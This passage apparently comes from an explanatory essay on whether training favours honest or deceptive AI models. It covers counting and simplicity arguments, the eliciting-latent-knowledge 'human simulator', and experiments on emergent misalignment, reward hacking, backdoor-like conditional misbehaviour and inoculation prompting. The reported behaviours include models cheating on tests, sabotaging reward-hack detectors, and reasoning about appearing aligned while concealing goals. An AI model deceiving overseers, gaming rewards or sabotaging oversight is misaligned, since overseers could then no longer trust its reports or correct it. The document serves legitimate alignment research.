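Hubinger's critics doubted that this had been his argument all along, because in his 2022 talk he said there was essentially one internally aligned model. That can't be right if one counts parameter settings, since many settings give the same model. Hubinger answered that the talk was informal. Belrose also objected that conclusions about random programs on an idealized computer needn't hold for gradient descent. Hubinger accepts that such a computer is a poor model of a neural network in many ways, but he uses it because it is possible to reason about. He says most of the realistic adjustments he knows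 of don't change the conclusion.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Hubinger said he would be happy to count actual parameter settings, but added, "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively." Turner replied that this was basically his position too. Belrose suggested using a Gaussian process, the mathematical model of very wide random networks. Hubinger said that this was exactly the kind of argument he liked, but that it would be hard to connect such a model to something as high-level as deception. Belrose had never seen anyone make the argument that way.

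### How counting relates to simplicity

People continued to use counting arguments after the essay. The online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) asks why an AI would pursue anything other than what it was trained to pursue, and answers, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting models adds once one weights them by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket probably will too, but this inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. The reviewer thought that training should likewise favor the simplest goal that fits.

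Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. To put numbers on his reply, suppose that a model's goal takes up 20 bits and that one of the 2^20 possible settings means "be helpful". Counting the settings gives about a million other goals for each helpful one. In terms of simplicity, specifying "be helpful" takes 20 bits, while leaving the goal open takes none. If each extra bit halves the probability, the odds against "be helpful" are again about a million to one.

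The two methods agree because both assume that all 2^20 goals do equally well in training and that the bits are set at random. Like Hubinger, Byrnes defends the assumption of equal performance by arguing that almost any goal gives a capable model a reason to play along. This argument presupposes a model that can already plan and deceive. Byrnes grants that counting provides negligible evidence about systems for which scheming isn't a realistic option. He includes among these the CoinRun agents, which learned to seek the coin once researchers had moved it in a few training levels.

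The assumption that chance fills in the bits is harder to defend. A model has to learn to plan before it can deceive, and until then its goals affect its score. Training would therefore have shaped the 20 bits well before they stopped affecting the score. The resulting goals might still differ from what the trainers wanted, but there is no reason to expect them to resemble a random draw from all possible goals.

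### Starting from uncertainty

Carlsmith's own "hazy" version is less exposed to these objections, because it gives scheming substantial weight without claiming to know which goals training favors.

Belrose and Pope say that the hazy version fails in the same way, because there are also many ways to overfit, and someone who knew nothing else would have given overfitting substantial weight too. Carlsmith accepts this but doesn't think giving it that weight would have been unreasonable before anyone had seen the results. He extends his restaurant comparison to a man named Bob, about whose tastes nothing is known. If most restaurants in Bob's city are Chinese, it is sensible to guess that he had dinner at a Chinese one. The city also has 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob in fact played golf. The guess that he saw a movie would have been wrong, but that mistake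 is little evidence about where he ate.

Carlsmith argues that neural networks' success at avoiding overfitting counts against deception only if someone can name a property that training prefers and that deceptive models lack. A preference for models that behave the same way in training and afterward doesn't rule out schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, so the question is again whether deceptive models are simpler than honest ones.

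Carlsmith is right that one failed guess doesn't refute another about a different subject, but the size of the failure matters. In the addition example, training overcame odds of 10^185,000,000 to one, so a large number of possible schemers is little evidence by itself of what training will produce. Carlsmith also says that good evidence about what training favors would quickly outweigh the counting argument. But showing that an argument for scheming is weak doesn't establish that the probability of scheming is only 0.1%, so Belrose and Pope still need evidence that training disfavors schemers.

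Proponents of this reply briefly give two reasons to think that neural networks are biased against scheming. Deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it can escape.

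These are the kind of reasons Carlsmith asked for, but neither is decisive. A model that reasons in writing can spread a long chain of thought over many passes through the network instead of fitting it into one. Language models must also learn to respond to small changes in their input, since one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't address the arguments about the path of training, such as the claim that a rough early goal could easily grow into a long-term one. Carlsmith points out that these arguments need separate answers.

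### Whether people had to solve overfitting first

One commenter doubted that the history of neural networks is reassuring. The first attempts to train them presumably went wrong in various ways, including overfitting, and people worked hard to find techniques to prevent these failures. Their eventual success doesn't show that the original worry was mistaken. On this view, nobody has yet found the techniques to prevent scheming, and there may be only one chance to get it right.

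The evidence supports this only in part. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network generalized well without the usual safeguards against overfitting, and in very small experiments, networks drawn at random also generalized if they fit the training data. Much of the resistance to overfitting therefore seems to come from the networks themselves.

The reply is stronger for shortcuts. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. Another commenter called this misleading because training has no access to what people want. People have learned to guess how a network will generalize from a given dataset, and when it goes wrong they collect different data and try again. Researchers dealt with CoinRun this way, but they could see the agent run past the coin. A deceptive model would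 try to avoid any behavior its trainers would correct.

### Deceptive models generalize too

Hubinger accepts that networks generalize well, and his own argument depends on it. In a discussion with Turner about his 2022 talk, he said that simplicity bias makes good generalization possible for both people and networks. But he added that "pure simplicity bias doesn't actually get you alignment." He argued that even if people and AI systems shared 99% of their inductive biases, the shared biases would be the ones any system needs to learn from real-world data, and they wouldn't include a preference for human goals.

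Sterkenburg and colleagues would dispute his explanation of generalization, but the distinction he draws doesn't depend on it. An overfitted network does badly on new examples from the same source as its training data, while a deceptive model does well on them because it has learned the task and has a reason to perform it. Held-out test data can therefore expose an overfitted network but can't distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one while both give the right answers.

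Description lengths show why success in one case doesn't carry over to the other. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits, and storing a million answers takes about 14 million, while the rule for addition stays the same length. With enough data, a preference for short descriptions will therefore favor the rule. Belrose and Pope overlook the bits an overfitted network needs to store the training answers when they joke that overfitting is simpler than generalizing because such a network could give the same answer to every new problem.

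An honest model and a deceptive model would both contain the rule for addition, so neither would need a table of memorized answers. They would differ in other parts, such as a pointer to the trainers' wishes in one and a long-term goal in the other, and those parts take the same number of bits to describe after a thousand examples as after a billion. More data of the same kind increases the number of bits needed to overfit, but doesn't change the difference between these two models. The record of good generalization therefore refutes the assumption that training picks evenly among all the functions that fit the data, but it doesn't show which of the two models is simpler.

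## What training data can and cannot decide between honest and deceptive models

If shortcuts come from the training data, better data might also prevent deception. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues predict that training will favor the model that takes the fewest total bits to describe and to correct where its predictions differ from the training labels. They tested this on colored digits and did not discuss honesty, so extending it to honest and deceptive models is speculative. The extension is still useful because it distinguishes cases where more data would help from cases where it would make no difference or make things worse.

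### If the deceptive model slips

Suppose a deceptive model sometimes mistakes a test for a real opportunity to misbehave, and its trainers notice. If it slips at random in one example out of 10,000, specifying the corrections takes about 0.0015 bits per example, or about 15 bits per slip. An honest model doesn't need these corrections. If the deceptive model's description is 10 bits shorter, a single slip outweighs that advantage. If the description is 1,000 bits shorter, outweighing the advantage takes about 68 slips, or about 680,000 examples.

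In this situation more data favors honesty, just as more pictures of waterbirds on land favor a network that looks at the bird. But training could also remove the slips by making the deceptive model better at recognizing tests. That may make its description longer, though perhaps not by much if the model already understands its situation well. Once it stops slipping, further examples no longer favor the honest model.

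### If both models always give the same answers

A deceptive model that behaves perfectly throughout training fits the data exactly as well as an honest one. Every example adds the same number of bits to both totals, so the totals differ only by the difference in length between the two models' descriptions. Under a prior of 2^(−K), a difference of 10 bits makes the model with the shorter description 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely, regardless of the number of training examples.

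Nobody can measure the description length of a large model to within 10 bits, so even when the theory implies that one kind of model is almost certain, we can't tell which kind. The odds also depend on how strongly training favors short descriptions. If each extra bit lowered a model's probability by 7% instead of half, a 10-bit difference would give odds of about two to one.

### A model that predicts what people will say

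Labels also contain mistakes, which can favor a dishonest model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example of an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show next, given the camera's view and a possible series of actions. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

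Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it would predict the video incorrectly. The designers add a reporter, a second part that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

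Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

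The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people are right. But if a diamond is stolen without a visible trace, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe. If the training labels contain no mistakes, both models fit them equally well, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says the AI has "no reason to prefer" either one. Training may still favor whichever is simpler.

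The human simulator is dishonest, but it needn't be deceptive in Hubinger's sense, because it may have no goal beyond giving the expected answer. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano discusses a broader category, the instrumental policy, which includes any model that answers well only because good answers reduce its training loss. A deceptive model that is trying to keep its training loss low would also have reason to tell people what they expect to hear, even when they are wrong. Mistakes in the labels can therefore favor a human simulator or a deceptive model over an honest one.

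### What predictable mistakes are worth

Suppose people label 100,000 yes-or-no questions and get 1% of them wrong, in ways that someone who understood them well could predict. An honest model that can't predict the mistakes needs corrections of

100,000 × [0.01 · log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 · log₂(1/0.99)] ≈ 8,080 bits

A model that predicts the labels perfectly needs no corrections, so it has the smaller total if its description is less than 8,080 bits longer than the honest model's. The table shows how this threshold changes.

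| Share of labels with a predictable mistake | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810 bits | 8,080 bits | 80,800 bits |
| 0.1% | 110 bits | 1,140 bits | 11,400 bits |
| 0.01% | 15 bits | 150 bits | 1,470 bits |

If the human simulator takes 5,000 more bits to describe and 1% of the labels are wrong, the honest model has the smaller total up to about 62,000 labels. After that, more data of the same quality favors the simulator. With more data, Marty and colleagues' networks similarly switched from using the shape of the digit to using a watermark that predicted the noisy labels better.

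Labeling mistakes give a model an advantage only if it can predict them. Random mistakes take the same number of bits to encode under every model, because no model can predict them. Neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even from data with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. But this doesn't show that they cope equally well with predictable mistakes.

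Christiano uses this distinction in an earlier post, *A problem and three ideas*. Suppose a person counting chairs misses one that is hidden from view. If the model hasn't detected the chair either, the wrong label does not push the model toward imitating people. Christiano therefore hopes to produce labels with no errors the model can detect, which is easier than producing perfect ones.

The kind of mistake people make also matters. If people always miss thefts that happen at night, a model could be wrong about night thefts and answer honestly about everything else. Describing that exception might take 100 bits and save nearly all of the 8,080, without simulating a person. A full human simulator has more of an advantage when people's mistakes are varied but all follow from the way they think.

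### Why either reporter could be simpler

Christiano and colleagues point out that the direct translator gets longer as the predictor's view of the world gets further from people's, because it has to specify how to find each human concept in the predictor's calculations. If the predictor works with atoms or physical fields, even counting the people in a room could require a long translation. The human simulator seems more complex at first because it needs a whole model of how people reason, but its length depends only on the people.

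They make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In their example, the predictor models every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block. People explain what they see in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move at a certain speed. To detect an object, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator only has to store how the object behaves, so its description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter.

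The simulator could be even shorter if the predictor already contains a good model of people. In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano supposes that the predictor takes a trillion bits, the honest reporter another 10,000 and the simulator only another 1,000. The honest reporter needs more because it has to specify what human language means, while the simulator can reuse the predictor's model of people. The 9,000-bit difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the whole model, but under a prior of 2^(−K) it would make the honest version 2^9,000 times less likely.

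Christiano proposes removing this disadvantage by making the honest reporter's extra bits useful elsewhere. His method trains both reporters together and requires them to agree on a set of carefully labeled questions. This restricts what the model can believe about people, since a randomly chosen model of people would almost never use language correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 does, the requirement to agree saves 10,000 bits in describing the people:

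1. The world model and both reporters take a trillion + 11,000 bits.
2. Agreement saves 10,000 of them.
3. The remaining total is a trillion + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human-predicting reporter alone.

Even if this works, it only makes the two options equal, so something else still has to favor honesty. Evan Hubinger worked on the idea with Christiano and describes numerous problems with it, and some fixes, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

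Another approach is to penalize computation. The human simulator must work out what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This penalty may not be enough if the training questions are easy. In that case, simulating a person takes a fixed amount of work, but translating takes more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues think a well-chosen dataset might make the honest reporter, the direct translator, faster. The choice of questions could then matter even when both reporters answer all of them correctly.

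Other ways of favoring the honest reporter are easier to defeat. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

### Whether two models ever fit equally well

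The assumption that honest and deceptive models fit the training data equally well is an idealization. A deceptive model has to work out when to act honest, and if this uses capacity that it needs for its task, it will fit the data slightly worse. Suppose its loss is higher by a millionth of a bit per example. The difference reaches 10 bits after 10 million examples, which is enough to cancel odds of about 1,000 to one in its favor, and 1,000 bits after a billion. Since language models train on trillions of words, even a tiny difference per example could add up.

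Predictable label mistakes have the opposite effect. One mistake in every 26 million yes-or-no labels would cancel a handicap of a millionth of a bit per label. Which model fits better could therefore depend on whether the labels are accurate enough for the deceptive model's extra reasoning to matter.

Real training may not respond to differences this small. Stochastic gradient descent uses noisy gradient estimates from small batches of examples, and learning can almost stop once a network fits most examples well. Training might then be no better at separating two models with nearly equal fit than two with identical fit. The ideal compressor also compares complete models, while gradient descent has to get from one to the other by small changes.

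### How pretraining changes what is simple

Developers usually pretrain a network on a large amount of text and then train it to answer questions using a much smaller set of examples. Marty and colleagues note that pretraining can make a complex rule easier to learn. The relevant comparison during the later training is therefore how many additional bits honest and deceptive models each require.

Pretraining on human writing could help honesty. A network that predicts text well must learn many of the concepts that people use, which may leave less for the direct translator to translate. But predicting text also means predicting what people will say, so the same training makes a human simulator easier to learn. Human writing also contains many accounts of lying and scheming. It isn't obvious which kind of model benefits most.

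Pretraining could also shrink the difference in complexity between the honest reporter and the human simulator. As a made-up example, suppose it reduces the number of bits needed to specify the honest reporter from 10,000 to 50, and the human simulator from 1,000 to 100. The honest reporter goes from a 9,000-bit disadvantage to a 50-bit advantage. But if 1% of the labels contain predictable mistakes, that advantage disappears after about 620 labels, about six of which are wrong. Label quality could therefore matter more once both models take few bits to specify.

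It is also uncertain how closely a network's concepts match human ones. Christiano and colleagues observe that researchers can recognize some structures inside large language models but cannot recognize many others. They think more capable models may become harder to understand. If so, honest translation could become harder again, even for a model that is fluent in human language.

### Which new data could help

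To separate an honest reporter from a human simulator, designers need questions that people would get wrong but whose answers the designers know in some other way. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the video of it. That person knows what happened, while someone who only watched the video would be fooled. In an earlier post, Christiano suggests collecting more evidence, such as extra camera footage, answers from many people and computer records, to catch mistakes in the ordinary labels.

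Such questions reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 questions would fool ordinary observers but are labeled correctly. A model that predicts those observers' answers needs about 8,080 bits of corrections to match the labels, while an honest model needs none. Simplicity bias would then favor the human simulator only if, before corrections, it were more than about 8,080 bits shorter than the honest model.

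A model could still learn to predict the people who made the better labels rather than to answer honestly. For example, a model that checks the video for every trick a person might think of would get all the tampering questions right, but still fail to report a theft that relied on physics no human understands. Giving people AI assistants would extend what they can label correctly, but a model could learn to predict the assisted people too. However the designers produce their labels, a model that predicts the labels perfectly will fit them at least as well as an honest one.

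Better labeling can still help by making the labeling process more complicated to predict. Christiano supposes that a model needs 1,000 bits to predict ordinary labels and 2,000 to predict more careful ones. Better labeling also reduces the number of questions on which a human simulator would mislead people.

These questions are less useful against a deceptive model that knows the truth. It could answer all of them correctly as long as it recognized that it was in training. They would expose it only if it wrongly believed that nobody could check its answer, so the designers would again be relying on it to make a mistake.

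Designers can also reduce the number of mistakes that training rewards. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if training an honest reporter takes only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. If it takes a billion, the error rate might need to be near one in a billion. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the model. They think these mistakes are more manageable than an inductive bias against honesty.

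Recent work is less reassuring about people's systematic mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) considers debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and people help judge them. Asking people the same question repeatedly can average out random mistakes but not systematic ones, so the debate procedure would have to give safe results despite the systematic ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents do alignment research, training will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, and that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.

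Adding reviewers may therefore help much less than it seems. Three reviewers who each miss 1% of mistakes will all miss only one mistake in a million if their errors are independent, but they could all miss the same 1% if they share a blind spot. By the compression argument, shared blind spots are especially harmful because a model can learn to predict them.

Christiano reports that many of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he has talked to expect to find a way to make capable models generalize toward honestly reporting what they believe. Their best argument is that a model already has to understand a situation to act well in it, so describing that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions. Many alignment researchers doubt this. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposes training models to be honest where people can check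 their answers, then testing whether they remain honest where people can't.

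## Experiments on whether honest or deceptive behavior is easier to learn

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on one narrow kind of behavior and measured how far it spread. Their experiments show which of several possible generalizations a model learns from the same examples, and one group took measurements to explain why. None of the groups set out to compare an honest model with a deceptive one that gives the same answers.

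### How a narrow bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 coding requests, with answers that had security holes and didn't mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

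They also trained a model on user requests for insecure code for educational purposes, and that model passed the same test. Both models had learned to write bad code, so the behavior that spread was not simply a habit of writing it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, among other subjects. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

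Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens a feature the model learned in pretraining, general misbehavior may take very few additional bits to describe. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many, and thousands of rewards can add up to a lot of information.

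These results measure how often models misbehave after training, and that rate depends heavily on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that it changes with the questions, the AI judge and the cutoffs for the judge's scores. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that fine-tuning on unusual but harmless tastes in art also made 5.88% of coherent answers count as misaligned, compared with the 4.01% another group had reported for insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything sinister.

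The models in these experiments give bad answers during training because training rewards those answers, and they keep giving them to anyone who asks, so the basic effect also does not involve deception of the kind Hubinger describes.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers about everything. Both behaviors would fit the training data, but models usually learn the general one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026).

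They first needed an example of each solution in a form small enough to study. In earlier work, Turner and colleagues had shown that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. An adapter leaves the model's original weights W alone and adds a small adjustable part to one of its layers:

output = W·x + b·(a·x)

Here x is the layer's input, and a and b are lists of numbers. The adapter measures how strongly the input points in direction a and adds that much of direction b to the output. Training adjusts only a and b.

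Ordinary training produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · (change in answers to other questions)

The penalty measures the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their predictions differ. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice and still behaved well elsewhere. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but without the penalty it finds a different one.

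They then compared the two solutions on the medical data alone, using two measures:

- Efficiency is how low a loss a solution achieves for a given size of change to the parameters. If one solution needs a change of size 10 to reach a certain loss and the other needs 15, the first is more efficient.
- Stability is how little the loss rises when random noise disturbs the solution's parameters.

The general solution did better on both. It also changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more, which suggests that it uses a distinction the model already relied on, while the narrow solution requires the model to learn a more specialized one.

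This is the closest measurement so far of a preference between two solutions that fit the same data. Most experiments on shortcuts infer such a preference from the solution that training produces. Soligo and colleagues also produced the solution that training doesn't favor, and found two properties, efficiency and stability, that could explain why. Both concern ease of learning. Efficiency resembles the preference for small weights that Puli and colleagues blame for shortcuts, and stability resembles a preference for flat minima. Neither is a measure of description length, although "give harmful answers" is also a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about medicine".

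For the same amount of change to the parameters, the general solution reaches a lower loss than the other one, so training to reduce the loss favors it. The loss would not favor either an honest or a deceptive model if both fit the data exactly equally well.

The result also doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute over deception. Both of these solutions are bad, and training favors the one that behaves the same way everywhere. By analogy, a model trained to be honest on some questions might most easily learn to be honest on all of them. But a deceptive model is also consistent, since it always pursues the same goal.

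### Whether the preference holds up

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested the preference by varying the training to see whether the narrow solution ever appears without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell, and looked for a run that fit the data as well as another but stayed better behaved in general. The differences they found shrank toward zero as they tested the models on more answers. All the runs may have ended at much the same solution, so the experiment shows how strongly training favors that solution but not what other solutions were available.

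Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between learning a behavior and spreading it. They fine-tuned five models of different designs on unsafe medical or sports advice, with many different settings, and measured the share of unsafe answers inside and outside the training subject. The two shares roughly satisfy

Φ⁻¹(share outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(share inside)

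The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how fast the behavior spreads as the model learns it. For a given pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, models from different companies mostly fell near the same line.

Neither weight decay nor training small adapters instead of all the weights changed the slope much. If training produces the general solution because it needs smaller changes to the parameters, one might expect a stronger penalty on large weights to favor it more. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't find this in the range they tested, which is some evidence that efficiency isn't the whole explanation.

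The choice of which layers to train did matter. When only the first three layers could change, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63. When only the last three could change, it was 0.37, so the model could learn to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on its other answers. The preference for the general solution therefore depends partly on which layers are trained. It also depends on the behavior, since excessive flattery spread to new subjects almost completely, whichever layers were trained.

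Even the "general" solution does not apply equally to all questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model's internal representations of the test questions with those of the training questions. The further a test question was from the training questions, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, while keeping the content the same cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

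They also questioned whether different bad datasets lead to the same solution. Removing the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised its rate to 15.28%. Soligo and colleagues' comparison may therefore hold for bad advice but not for every kind of bad behavior.

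### Misbehavior that waits for a cue

In practice, bad examples are usually a small part of a dataset that also shows good behavior. The good examples then have an effect similar to Soligo and colleagues' penalty, because a generally harmful model no longer fits the data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained on such mixtures learn to misbehave only in certain contexts.

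In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when told to write its answers inside a Python template, as in the insecure-code examples, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

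Training on good examples afterward can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave such models up to 10,000 good examples and found that they passed the standard test but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported that a Qwen model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and to stay well behaved when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could relapse.

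In these results, a fine-tuned GPT-4o changes its behavior sharply after an instruction about formatting. This weakens the argument that networks are biased against the abrupt changes that scheming requires.

However, these models have only a limited resemblance to a deceptive model. They misbehave when a prompt looks like the part of their training that rewarded misbehavior, whereas a deceptive model would behave well on everything that looks like training and misbehave when it concludes that training is over. The experiments don't show any model timing its misbehavior to serve a goal.

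### When a model learns to cheat

In most of these studies, researchers deliberately wrote the bad examples. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes a case in which the model found the bad behavior during ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a test program stop early and report success.

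They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models, choosing ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded:

- When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.
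- When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned. In one example, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Dubiński and colleagues later studied this same dependence on context.

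MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions for the training tasks. In one version, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model cheated as much as before, on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

The result supports the view that the data cause the problem. The instructions are part of the training data, and changing them had a large effect even though the kind of model and the rewarded behavior stayed the same. Cheating against the designers' wishes is plausibly what a generally untrustworthy assistant would do, while cheating with permission is consistent with following instructions. If so, changing one sentence in the instructions can change which kind of assistant the examples fit.

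But the data have this effect only because the model already connects cheating on a test with sabotage. A network with no knowledge of people would have no basis for connecting them. The connection presumably comes from pretraining data, but by the time reinforcement learning begins, it acts as part of the learner's inductive bias. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how much of the problem is due to the data, though it does show that designers can fix much of it without changing the learner.

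Reward hacking doesn't always generalize so widely. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with real coding tasks, it led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

### What rewording the instructions changes

Later work shows that inoculation has more effect on when a model misbehaves than on what it is able to do. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction tends to work better the more strongly it brings out the bad behavior before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This makes sense if the instruction already produces some of the behavior that training would otherwise instill. For example, if a model already flatters users when told to, training on flattering responses puts less pressure on it to flatter users in general.

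Prompts can still bring out the bad behavior after training. In a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that even instructions that meant the opposite of the training instruction could bring it back if they were worded similarly. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's training.

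Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, compared inoculation with a penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used. They trained a small Qwen model on programming problems where it could cheat the grader by writing its own empty test. One method penalized any change in the model's answers under the training instructions. Their own method penalized only changes in how the model behaves with no special instructions. The table gives the share of answers in which the model cheated and the share of problems it really solved.

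| Training | Cheating, usual instructions | Cheating, instructions that forbid it | Problems solved, usual instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Standard | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Inoculation | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalty on all change | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| Penalty on change in default behavior | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

After standard training, the model cheated about as often whether or not the instructions forbade it. Inoculation helped only a little, though Zhao and colleagues measured cheating itself, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not tried to prevent. With the penalty on default behavior, the model almost never cheated and kept most of the improvement in its real work. Zhao and colleagues think the penalty made cheating so rare early in training that reinforcement learning seldom rewarded it. If so, the outcome depended on the path of training, because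 cheating and honest work could both earn the reward and the model learned whichever it tried more often.

All these figures measure how often training produced each behavior, not how simple either behavior is. The Anthropic model comes closest to hiding a goal, since it reasoned about concealing one. But it earned its reward by cheating openly on the tasks, rather than by behaving well throughout training to protect a goal.

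### Rewarding confessions

If bad behavior spreads because it is the easiest to learn, designers might arrange the rewards so that honesty is easier. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI reported trying this with GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After giving its answer, the model writes a confession, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. An AI judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

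The separation removes the usual motive to lie. A model that cheats on a test may lose its reward if it admits this in its answer, but it loses nothing by admitting it in the confession. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is then easier than lying. To be honest, the model only has to report what it did, while to lie it has to invent something that gets past the judge. The optimistic researchers Christiano talked to made a similar argument.

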